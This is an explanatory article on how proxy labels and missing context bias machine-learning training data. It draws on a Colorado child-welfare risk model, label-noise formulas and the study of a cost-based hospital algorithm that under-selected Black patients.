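# Missing context and stand-in labels as sources of bias in AI training data

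## What a label records and what it stands for

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples with answers attached. A bank that wants to automate loan approval, for instance, gathers records of its past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, such as income, occupation and number of credit cards, which are called *inputs* or features. It also contains the *label*, which is whether the borrower repaid the loan. Training adjusts the model to predict the label from the inputs, and engineers then test it on examples they held back. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a loan system like this as its running example, with a dataset of 1,000 people split into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

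The labels of the 300 come from the same source as the labels of the 600. If that source introduced a mistake, the model learns it and then scores well on the test for repeating it. Two faults of this kind occur in fields as different as medicine, criminal justice and chatbot training. Sometimes the label stands in for something that nobody recorded, as medical spending may stand in for illness, and sometimes the dataset lacks the facts needed to interpret a case.

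### From a phone call to a row in a dataset

Both faults are unusually well documented at a child-protection agency in Colorado, which Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*. People who are worried about a child call a hotline, and three-quarters of the calls come from teachers, police officers, doctors and others who are legally required to report. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. On the next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers hears the full account read aloud, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator. The team sends one for roughly 30 percent of referrals. If the investigator finds serious danger, the agency may take the child into foster care.

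The same kind of referral also becomes a row in the training data for a risk model that the county uses. The inputs are several hundred items about the household, covering demographics (without race, ethnicity or disability), earlier dealings with the child-welfare system, and limited data from other social services. They don't include what the caller said, because the text of a referral never goes to the state servers that run the model. The label is whether the agency removed the child from home within two years. No record exists of how much danger each child was in. The developers chose removal because it was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's files, though it involves some discretion.

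The model doesn't receive the allegation, and it uses removal from the home as a stand-in for danger. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history, but the model can't factor that allegation into its score. A child with a long history will probably get a high score even when the new call describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

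The model is decent by ordinary standards. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, and it ranks a child whom the agency later removed above one whom it did not about 76 percent of the time. Grimon and Mills then ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children, in which the teams could consult the score for some families and not for others. Children in the families with a score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. This is good evidence that the score helps people who have just heard the call, but much weaker evidence for using the row on its own, because no arm of the trial made decisions from the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would probably have done worse than the teams did with its help.

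Context can go missing even when the person who knows the case fills in the form. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared a risk questionnaire adopted by more than 30 US states with the notes of the caseworkers who used it. In these early findings, the questionnaire scores did not match what the caseworkers had written about risk in the family.

### Constructs, proxies and validity

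Social scientists have long had words for these problems, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought that vocabulary into the study of algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness*. The *construct* is what one wants to know or predict, such as danger to a child, illness or creditworthiness. Often nobody can observe it directly. A *proxy label* is a label that stands in for it. *Context* is information about an example's circumstances that would change its correct label or prediction, like the caller's account in Colorado.

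Jacobs and Wallach begin with something as simple as height. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement of it is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error. With a ruler the errors mostly scatter around zero, so the average of many measurements settles on *h*. Now take the heights from dating profiles. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging any number of profiles leaves that exaggeration in place, and it leaves more of it in the figures for men.

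This second kind of error is *label bias*, a systematic difference between the proxy label and the construct. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) uses the term the same way, for proxies that "systematically diverge from the underlying outcomes of interest".

Using a proxy requires a further assumption. Someone who measures socioeconomic status by income in effect assumes that status equals income (*s = i*), and will misclassify an artist who has a fortune in the bank but hardly any earnings. How much this matters depends partly on whether a better measure is available. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, distinguish constructs that researchers could measure at some expense, such as a patient's health needs, from those they cannot measure at all, such as a person's true offending. Researchers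 can at least try to pay for better labels for health needs.

The degree to which a measure captures its construct is its *construct validity*. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, to be argued from seven kinds of evidence. Their example is the models that many US school districts use to infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. One such model gave a low score to a teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought highly of her, which suggests that it measures something else. Another teacher, in New York City, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. That is a failure of reliability, the related requirement that a measure give similar results when the construct has not changed. Measures can also agree without being valid, as two crime-risk scores will tend to do if both treat arrests as crimes. The framework has since spread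 to other areas, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

Even a carefully made label can differ from what its users want to know. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, considers a skin-cancer model trained on biopsy results. The biopsies may be reliable and the dataset may represent medical practice accurately, but US doctors typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage. A doctor using the model wants to know what a patient's diagnosis would be if practice were equally good for everyone. Tal argues that the usual measures of accuracy miss this difference because they count only matches with the labels.

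### Three kinds of label

A *recorded event* is something that happened and that an institution wrote down, such as a removal into foster care, a loan repayment, an arrest, a hospital bill or a death. A *self-report label* comes from the person it describes, as when people give their own height or describe their own mood. An *observer label* comes from someone else who looks at the example and judges it. The observer may be a worker who rates online comments for toxicity, or a language model doing the same job.

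Each kind of label tends to go wrong in its own way. Recorded events depend on what the institution does and notices. Suresh and Guttag give the example of managers who monitor one factory site more closely than the others and so record more mistakes there, even if the work there is no worse. Self-reports depend on memory and motive, and the dating profiles show the effect of motive.

For observer labels, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the error in a single label into three parts:

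εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here *j* is the item, *i* is the annotator (the person who labels it) and *t* is the occasion. The term β is the item's difficulty. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is hard to label because it doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term ρ is an annotator's consistent leaning, such as that of a layperson who keeps marking a true medical claim as false, and σ covers tiredness or distraction on the day. Asking the same annotator again helps with σ, and asking more annotators helps with ρ if they do not all lean the same way. Neither does much about β, because everyone sees the same unclear item. For subjective matters such as hate speech, Chew and colleagues also allow the true label to differ between annotators.

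These kinds of label overlap. A hospital records a diagnosis as an event, but the diagnosis is also a doctor's judgement about a patient. If doctors miss a condition more often in some groups than in others, as Suresh and Guttag point out, then a diagnosis is a worse proxy for having the condition in those groups. Foster care is similar, because the recorded event is an official's judgement about a family.

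### Why more data may not help

People often attribute a model's bias to unrepresentative samples, but unfair labels can also cause bias, and adding more data with the same kind of labels doesn't fix it. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker, who is hiring lab technicians, trains a model on CVs and people's ratings of the candidates, and it favours men. He adds many more women, but the model doesn't improve. The heart-attack model had lacked examples, while the hiring model had learned from ratings that were unfair to women, and every CV he added came with another rating of the same sort.

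Suresh and Guttag generalize the argument by treating a dataset as the output of a chain of functions. One function, *s*, picks the sample from the population. Another, *t*, turns the construct into the recorded label. Collecting more data changes *s*, but each new row still passes through *t*. They use "representation bias" for a fault in the sampling and "measurement bias" for a fault in how features or labels are produced. These are two of the seven sources of harm in their framework. The other five are the state of the world, fitting one model to groups that differ, the training objective, the benchmark, and how people use the finished system.

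Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, put numbers on the difference. They took seven datasets, which gave them eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and measured the gap in true positive rates, meaning the share of the truly positive cases in each group that the model catches. Removing the disadvantaged group from training altogether widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight. Flipping that group's positive labels to negative did far more:

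| Comparison | Original data | Group removed | One fifth of its positives flipped | All its positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, income | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Women and men, chest disease | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

With a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than keeping it in for six of the eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the noise. These results are also limited because Ceccon and colleagues treated the datasets' original labels as the truth, and those may be proxies themselves. Sampling also matters in some cases. About 45 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States, and Suresh and Guttag cite work in which a model trained on it did worse on some pictures from Pakistan and India.

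The same experiments are also relevant to *proxy features*, which are easy to confuse with proxy labels. A proxy feature is an input that carries information about something else, as a postcode may carry information about race. A model can reproduce a bias against a group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to that group, and the flipped labels did the most damage in datasets where the other inputs predicted group membership almost perfectly.

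A hiring model that rejects qualified women causes *allocative harm*, meaning it withholds a resource or an opportunity. *Representational harm* comes from how a system portrays a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) divides it into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure.

### A map of where labels come from

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents the whole process as a causal diagram, a set of points with arrows from causes to effects. The table shows what the diagram's five main points are for the Colorado referral and for the moderation of online comments.

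| | Meaning | Child-protection referral | Comment moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | recorded inputs | the family's history with the agency | the text of the comment |
| Z | context the model does not have | the caller's account | the conversation around it |
| D | decision | whether to investigate | whether to take it down |
| Y* | construct | danger to the child | toxicity |
| Y | proxy label | removal within two years | annotators' ratings |

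Arrows run from both X and Z to the human decision, but only from X to the algorithm's prediction. A measurement step connects Y* and Y, and label bias arises in that step. The arrow between the inputs and the outcomes can point either way. For example, a disease may produce the test results in a patient's file, or something recorded in the file may contribute to the disease.

Which sources of bias apply depends on whether there is also an arrow from D to the outcomes. For comments there is none, because taking a comment down does not change the rating an annotator gave it, so measurement error is the only one of Guerdan and colleagues' five sources of bias that applies. In child protection the arrow exists, and the other four also apply. An investigation may itself prevent harm (an intervention effect). Removal can be observed only for children whose cases an earlier team sent for investigation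 (selective labels), and those teams did not choose cases at random (selection bias). If the caller's account influenced both the team's decision and what later happened to the child, the missing context is a confounder, a hidden common cause of bias that standard statistical corrections cannot fully remove.

Guerdan and colleagues define Z as information the model lacks. An annotator can lack it too, for instance when rating a comment without seeing the thread it came from. The error then enters in the step from Y* to Y, so the label itself is wrong.

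The diagram also separates measurement, which means deciding how the construct relates to what is on record, from prediction. Engineers tend to treat the two as one task. Held-out data can check only the prediction, because no dataset contains Y*. A team that trains on Y without considering measurement has still assumed that Y* = Y. To expose such assumptions, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what worries remain. In Colorado, a model that predicted removals perfectly would still be predicting what the agency will do, and it would give a low score to a child whose abuse the agency never discovers.

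## How a model inherits the errors of its label

Real models fall short of the Oracle Test's perfect model, but training pushes them toward it. A little algebra shows how much label error ends up in each prediction.

### The average label

Suppose that 100 referrals in a county have identical inputs, and that the agency removed the child in 30 of them. Because the inputs are identical, the model has to give all 100 the same score. Training commonly penalises the squared distance between the score and the label, which is 1 for a removal and 0 otherwise. The total penalty is smallest when the score is 0.30, the average of the labels. The logarithmic penalty that many classifiers use is also smallest at 0.30. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore moves the score towards E[Y | X], the average proxy label among cases with inputs X.

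Let Y\* be the construct, as in the diagram of Guerdan and colleagues. The label equals the construct plus the label's error, Y = Y\* + (Y − Y\*), and taking averages gives

E[Y | X] = E[Y\* | X] + E[Y − Y\* | X]

The first term on the right is what the user wants to know. The second is the label's average error among cases with those inputs, and the model's prediction includes it. Even if label errors are rare overall, the model is right only if they average zero at every value of the inputs.

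### Random error

When labels are amounts, like the heights in the last section, averaging removes most of the random error but none of the error that the labels share. If single measurements are typically off by 10 units at random, the average of 100 is typically off by 1, and the average of 10,000 by 0.1.

Yes/no labels are less forgiving. A true case can only be mislabelled downwards, from 1 to 0, and a false case only upwards, so the errors can't cancel within each kind of case. Suppose each label flips at random with probability ρ, and let p be the true probability for some set of inputs. The share of positive labels is then (1 − ρ)p from true cases that kept their label plus ρ(1 − p) from false cases that lost theirs. This simplifies to

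(1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

which is the formula in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). It pulls every probability towards one half. With one label in ten flipped, a true probability of 90 percent becomes 82 percent, and a condition that affects 2 percent of people appears to affect 11.6 percent. More data only makes the model surer of the 11.6.

Label errors do less harm when a model only has to choose the likelier answer. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that a flip rate below one half leaves each case's probability on the same side of 50 percent, so the model still chooses correctly. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, and continued to do well until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. These results are reassuring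 for sorting pictures into categories, but less so for a health service that offers care to anyone above a 20 percent risk, because the service needs the probability itself, or at least a cutoff that allows for the distortion.

Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones, even when they are far fewer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that annotation errors can bias a study's estimates even when accuracy and agreement between annotators are high. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic raised the risk of a bad reaction, with a true effect of 1.0 on the logistic regression scale. They then replaced the true outcomes with labels from three imaginary AI annotators.

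| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of reactions to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug, 30% of reactions to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

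Yang and Wang also tested this on real data from a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 young pupils. The estimated effect was 0.44 using human graders' essay scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 using scores from eight language models. The model whose scores correlated best with the humans' did not give the estimate closest to theirs. The human scores are also observer labels, so we can't tell from this trial which estimate is closest to the programme's true effect.

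### When recording differs between groups

The two kinds of mistake in a yes/no label need not be equally common. Let *s* be the chance that the records show a true case, and *f* the chance that they show a case where there is none. Among people with true probability *p*, a share *sp* are true cases on record and a share *f*(1 − *p*) are false ones. The predicted rate is their sum:

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

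*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes the result as a scaled and shifted version of the true probability. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same formula for what a neural network estimates once training has converged.

If *s* and *f* are the same for everyone, and *s* is larger than *f*, the distortion is fairly harmless. Higher true risk still means a higher score, so a service with 500 places would give them to the same 500 people. This stops being true when *s* or *f* differs between groups.

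In an invented example, a health service covers a town and some villages, and 20 percent of people in both places need extra care. The clinic is in the town, where it records 90 percent of true need (*s* = 0.9). Villagers visit less often, and it records only 60 percent of theirs (*s* = 0.6). The clinic also wrongly records a need in 5 percent of people who have none (*f* = 0.05).

| Per 1,000 people | Town | Villages |
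|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 200 | 200 |
| True needs on record | 180 | 120 |
| False needs on record | 40 | 40 |
| All needs on record | 220 | 160 |
| Model's prediction | 22% | 16% |

A model that can distinguish people only by where they live predicts 22 percent for townspeople and 16 percent for villagers. If the service offers care to anyone at 20 percent or above, every townsperson qualifies and no villager does, though their needs are equal. Deleting the address wouldn't help the villagers, because with equal numbers of townspeople and villagers, the model would predict 19 percent for everyone and nobody would qualify.

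Need usually varies within each place as well, so a single cutoff on the score becomes two different cutoffs on need. Solving the formula for *p* shows that a score of 20 percent corresponds to a true probability of about 18 percent in the town and 27 percent in the villages, so a villager must be in considerably greater need to get the same offer.

Diabetes diagnoses in the United States have a gap of this kind. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, cite an estimate that 29 percent of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of those with insurance. If no one receives a false diagnosis, *f* is 0 and *s* is 0.71 for the uninsured and 0.84 for the insured. An uninsured person with a 10 percent chance of having diabetes would then get a score of 7.1 percent,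 and an insured person with the same chance would get 8.4 percent. Both scores are too low, but a screening programme that relied on them would be more likely to miss uninsured diabetics.

### Labels that are amounts

Spending, wages and test scores are amounts, and for these Mikhaeil and colleagues work out what happens in linear regression, the simplest common model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Let β be the coefficients that best predict the true outcome. The label's error can be split into a part that follows the inputs, a part proportional to the true outcome, and a remainder unrelated to either:

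Y − Y\* = Xα + γY\* + remainder

Adding Y\* to both sides gives Y = Xα + (1 + γ)Y\* + remainder. Since the inputs predict Y\* with coefficients β, a regression fitted to the proxy has the coefficients

(1 + γ)β + α

The factor 1 + γ, which corresponds to *s* − *f* in the yes/no case, scales all the coefficients equally. The α is more troublesome because it can make an input appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that distance from a hospital has no bearing on illness, so its β is zero, but people who live far away spend less on care when they are ill. Distance then has a negative α, and a model trained on spending rates remote patients as healthier.

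Unless the two distortions happen to cancel, the model's errors are correlated with the inputs, so its estimates are predictably too low for some kinds of people and too high for others. Mikhaeil and colleagues' bound on the extra squared error grows with the size of the distortion, γβ + α. Collecting more rows doesn't shrink the distortion, because the formulas already describe the regression over the whole population. The formulas cover only linear regression, but the decomposition of E[Y | X] applies to any model that learns the average label.

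### Why the usual tests pass

Testing would not reveal this, because the service with the town and the villages would test its model on held-out patients from the same clinic, which also recorded their needs. A need is on record for 22 percent of townspeople with a score of 22 percent and for 16 percent of villagers with a score of 16 percent. The model is therefore perfectly *calibrated* in each group, meaning that its predicted rates match the observed ones.

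A correct model, which gave everyone 20 percent, would look worse. It would seem to predict too little need in the town and too much in the villages, and its squared error on the held-out labels would be slightly higher, so a team choosing between the two models would pick the wrong one.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation with the same pattern. As the bias in one group's labels increased, the model remained calibrated against those labels but became less calibrated against the true ones.

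Fairness metrics that use the same labels inherit their errors. One common criterion is *sufficiency*, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. The health service's model satisfies it on the clinic's records. Other metrics compare how many people in each group get an offer, or how many of those in need are missed, and these would show a large difference between the town and the villages. But villagers also appear to need less care in the records, which would seem to explain the difference innocently. An accurate model can fail such metrics when groups differ, so the failure alone doesn't show that the labels are wrong.

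To measure how much a proxy label distorts an evaluation, researchers need a second, better set of labels for the same cases. Medical imaging sometimes has one, because experts outline a tumour or a bone by hand on scans that software has also outlined. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast scans with both kinds of outline. Their model did worse on younger patients. They scored it on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The gap between age groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the software's, an overstatement of 40 percent. When they trained a new model on the software's outlines, the gap against the experts' outlines grew to 0.066.

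Biased labels can also hide a gap between groups. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately shrank the outlines on some of the women's pictures in a set of face photographs. When they raised the share of shrunken outlines from half to three quarters, the gap between men and women seemed to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points. Measured on the clean outlines, it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points. The shrinking was artificial, so the experiment shows that biased labels can hide a gap but not how common this is.

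*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) scored one model's predictions on 76 neck scans against two sets of labels. The overlap was 0.897 with experts' outlines and 0.973 with outlines from another model. The second score was higher because both models had learned partly from the same experts' work and made similar mistakes. Of 63 statistical tests for unfairness, none was significant against the experts' outlines and 11 were significant against the machine labels, all of them for age. The age gap was actually smaller on the machine labels, at 0.6 points instead of 2.7, but the scores within each age group were also about four times less spread out, so a trivial difference became statistically significant. The scans came from a single hospital system, but using a model trained on a few expert labels to produce the rest, which caused the problem here, is a common way to save money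 on annotation.

### What causal criteria can and cannot establish

If the same metric can exaggerate or conceal a gap, a rule for when a proxy is safe to use would be useful. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) proposes one that depends on the direction of cause and effect.

Often the proxy is *downstream* of the construct, as when illness causes medical spending. Mhasawade and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased if, once the true state is known, the group gives no further information about the label (Y ⊥ A | Y\*, where A is the group and ⊥ means "is independent of"). For a yes/no label, *s* and *f* must each be equal across groups, so the clinic's records don't meet this condition. A proxy can also be *upstream*, as when high blood pressure today stands in for a stroke in ten years. The condition is then reversed, so once the blood pressure is known,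 the group must give no further information about the stroke (Y\* ⊥ A | Y).

They then ask what a sufficiency test on the proxy implies about sufficiency for the construct.

| Proxy | Model passes on the proxy | Model fails on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, downstream | Passes on the construct only under further assumptions | Fails on the construct |
| Unbiased, upstream | Passes on the construct | Fails on the construct only under further assumptions |
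| Biased | Fails on the construct, under further assumptions | No conclusion |

Even an unbiased downstream proxy can certify that a model is unfair but not that it is fair, because noise in the label may hide a real difference. Certifying fairness would require further assumptions about how informative the proxy is and whether separate effects cancel out, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact form of those assumptions to later work.

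Their simulations match the table. In one, a model trained on a biased proxy passed the test on that proxy but failed it on the true outcome, while a model trained on the true outcome failed it on the biased proxy. They also used synthetic data resembling the original patients' to rerun a hospital algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness. At the same score, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as an input made spending equal at the cutoff they studied but widened the gap in chronic conditions. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) likewise found, in theory and in experiments, that forcing a model to be fair on noisy labels without accounting for the noise can do harm.

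The rerun was informative because the data included a second measure, the count of chronic conditions, which Mhasawade and colleagues assumed to be unbiased. That assumption may not hold, because the count may depend on who gets diagnosed. Their method needs at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and a causal diagram based on knowledge of the field.

The clinic's records show why the data can't supply that knowledge. The villages' 16 percent would result if true need were 20 percent and the clinic recorded 60 percent of it, or if true need were about 13 percent and the clinic recorded 90 percent of it, as it does in the town. The two cases produce the same records but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model is unfair. Someone would have to examine people in the villages to find out which is true.

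There may be no equivalent of that visit for crime. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, consider models that predict rearrest when the real concern is reoffending. In their simplest case no arrest is false, so *f* is 0 and the predicted rate is *sp*. They reanalysed data on COMPAS, a commercial risk score that had higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for White ones. Some of its defenders had attributed this to the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues assumed instead that both groups reoffended equally often, and that the gap in rearrest rates came from White reoffenders whom the police never caught. The disparities remained, and under most assumptions about which scores the uncaught offenders had received, they were larger than in the original data. The arrest records cannot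 be used to determine which of those assumptions is right.

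## Recorded events used in place of outcomes: medical spending and arrests

Medical spending is probably the best-documented proxy label, because one research team obtained both a commercial algorithm's scores and the health records of the patients it had scored. Nobody has an equivalent record of who commits crimes, so the evidence on arrests is thinner and harder to interpret. Courts still use models trained on arrest data in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

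### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product at a large academic hospital. They did not name it, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Optum's Impact Pro. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

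The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

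The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so anyone who compared them only with that label would have found little wrong. At the median score, later spending was $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Obermeyer and colleagues also had data on how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Test results showed that, at a given score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe anaemia and diabetes. Earlier research had linked a difference in diabetes severity of this size to a 30 percent difference in death rates.

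The scores were misleading because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. The raw averages don't show this gap. Overall spending was 12 percent higher per Black patient than per White patient ($8,442 against $7,540), but Black patients had 58 percent more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

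Black patients also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may have trouble with transport, time off work or childcare, even when they have insurance. Some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

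Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias, which was in the label. The inputs also included the previous year's costs, and lower past spending would tend to produce a lower score.

To measure how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, repeating the swap until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A retrained model might not reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

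### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table shows the results for the 3 percent of the remaining patients whom each model scored highest.

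| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, but all three predicted the other labels reasonably well. The Black share of the group varied far more, and was almost twice as high with the model trained to predict chronic conditions as with the one trained to predict total cost.

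The models' predictive performance was a little less similar than Obermeyer and colleagues say. The patients chosen by the total-cost model accounted for over a third more spending than those chosen by the chronic-conditions model, which would matter to an insurer. But the two groups accounted for nearly the same share of avoidable costs, 18.7 and 18.2 percent, and those are the costs that extra nursing might prevent.

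### Did doctors correct the scores?

Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement quoted in a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the company said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

The hospital's enrolment records provide a test of this defence. Doctors had seen information from their patients' health records and insurance claims before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had kept the number of patients from each score band but picked them at random, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

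So the doctors could have corrected far more within the bands than they did. The comparison is imperfect because the simulations leave out practical influences on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attended.

### The case for predicting cost

In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". The claim was true, but whether it was an adequate defence depends on the programme's purpose.

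Care management is partly meant to save money, and it's reasonable to think that the patients with the highest future costs offer the largest savings. Cost is also convenient to use because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

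Even a hospital that wanted only to save money would have reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises that lead to expensive emergency treatment, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

The hospital needs to know how much each patient would benefit from the programme, and neither cost nor illness measures this exactly. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which may often be right, but a very ill patient can gain little from an extra nurse.

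### The limits of counting diagnoses

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It leaves out undiagnosed illness, as do the diabetes diagnoses that Mikhaeil and colleagues examined. The hospital's Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than its White patients (4.31 against 4.94), so they may have had fewer chances to be diagnosed, although they went to the emergency department more often.

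If doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8. The test results are a useful check because they don't depend on a diagnosis, though someone still has to order the test.

A count of illnesses also gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, instead of the same number of illnesses, the spending gap shrank from $1,801 to $1,144. More than a third of the original gap therefore came from differences in which illnesses the patients had.

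### Later tests

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. This is stronger evidence than re-analyzing the original data would provide, because the population is far larger and the company had no incentive to confirm the result.

Others have returned to the original study's data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used a sample of 1,024 patients to look for bad labels. Their method estimates how much data a neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group. The estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly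 when the label was total cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. This suggests that a small sample may be enough to identify a potentially biased label. It doesn't show that the alternative is correct, since the estimates for two groups may be similar under a label that is wrong for both.

Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, asked whether a hospital could reduce the racial gap without giving up any of its other goals. They trained models to predict illness and had each select 3 percent of patients, as the hospital's algorithm did. In one of their seven random splits of the data, the Black patients selected by the hospital's algorithm averaged 6.33 chronic conditions and the White patients averaged 5.14. The new model's averages were 7.44 and 7.35, so it chose sicker patients from both groups and almost closed the gap.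 Their statistical test supported reducing the gap by up to 64 percent with no loss of accuracy.

In that result, accuracy means finding the sickest patients. When Auerbach and colleagues defined it as finding the most expensive patients, they could no longer show that the hospital could narrow the gap without losing accuracy. This fits the experiment with three labels, in which the model that found more illness selected patients who accounted for less spending.

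Not every algorithm of this type has shown the problem. In 2020, the actuarial firm Milliman tested two of its own models, which use diagnoses and were designed for Medicare patients, and found no sign of racial bias under Obermeyer and colleagues' definition. This is weak evidence because Milliman was testing its own product, and a test that measures illness by diagnoses would miss any illness that doctors had not diagnosed.

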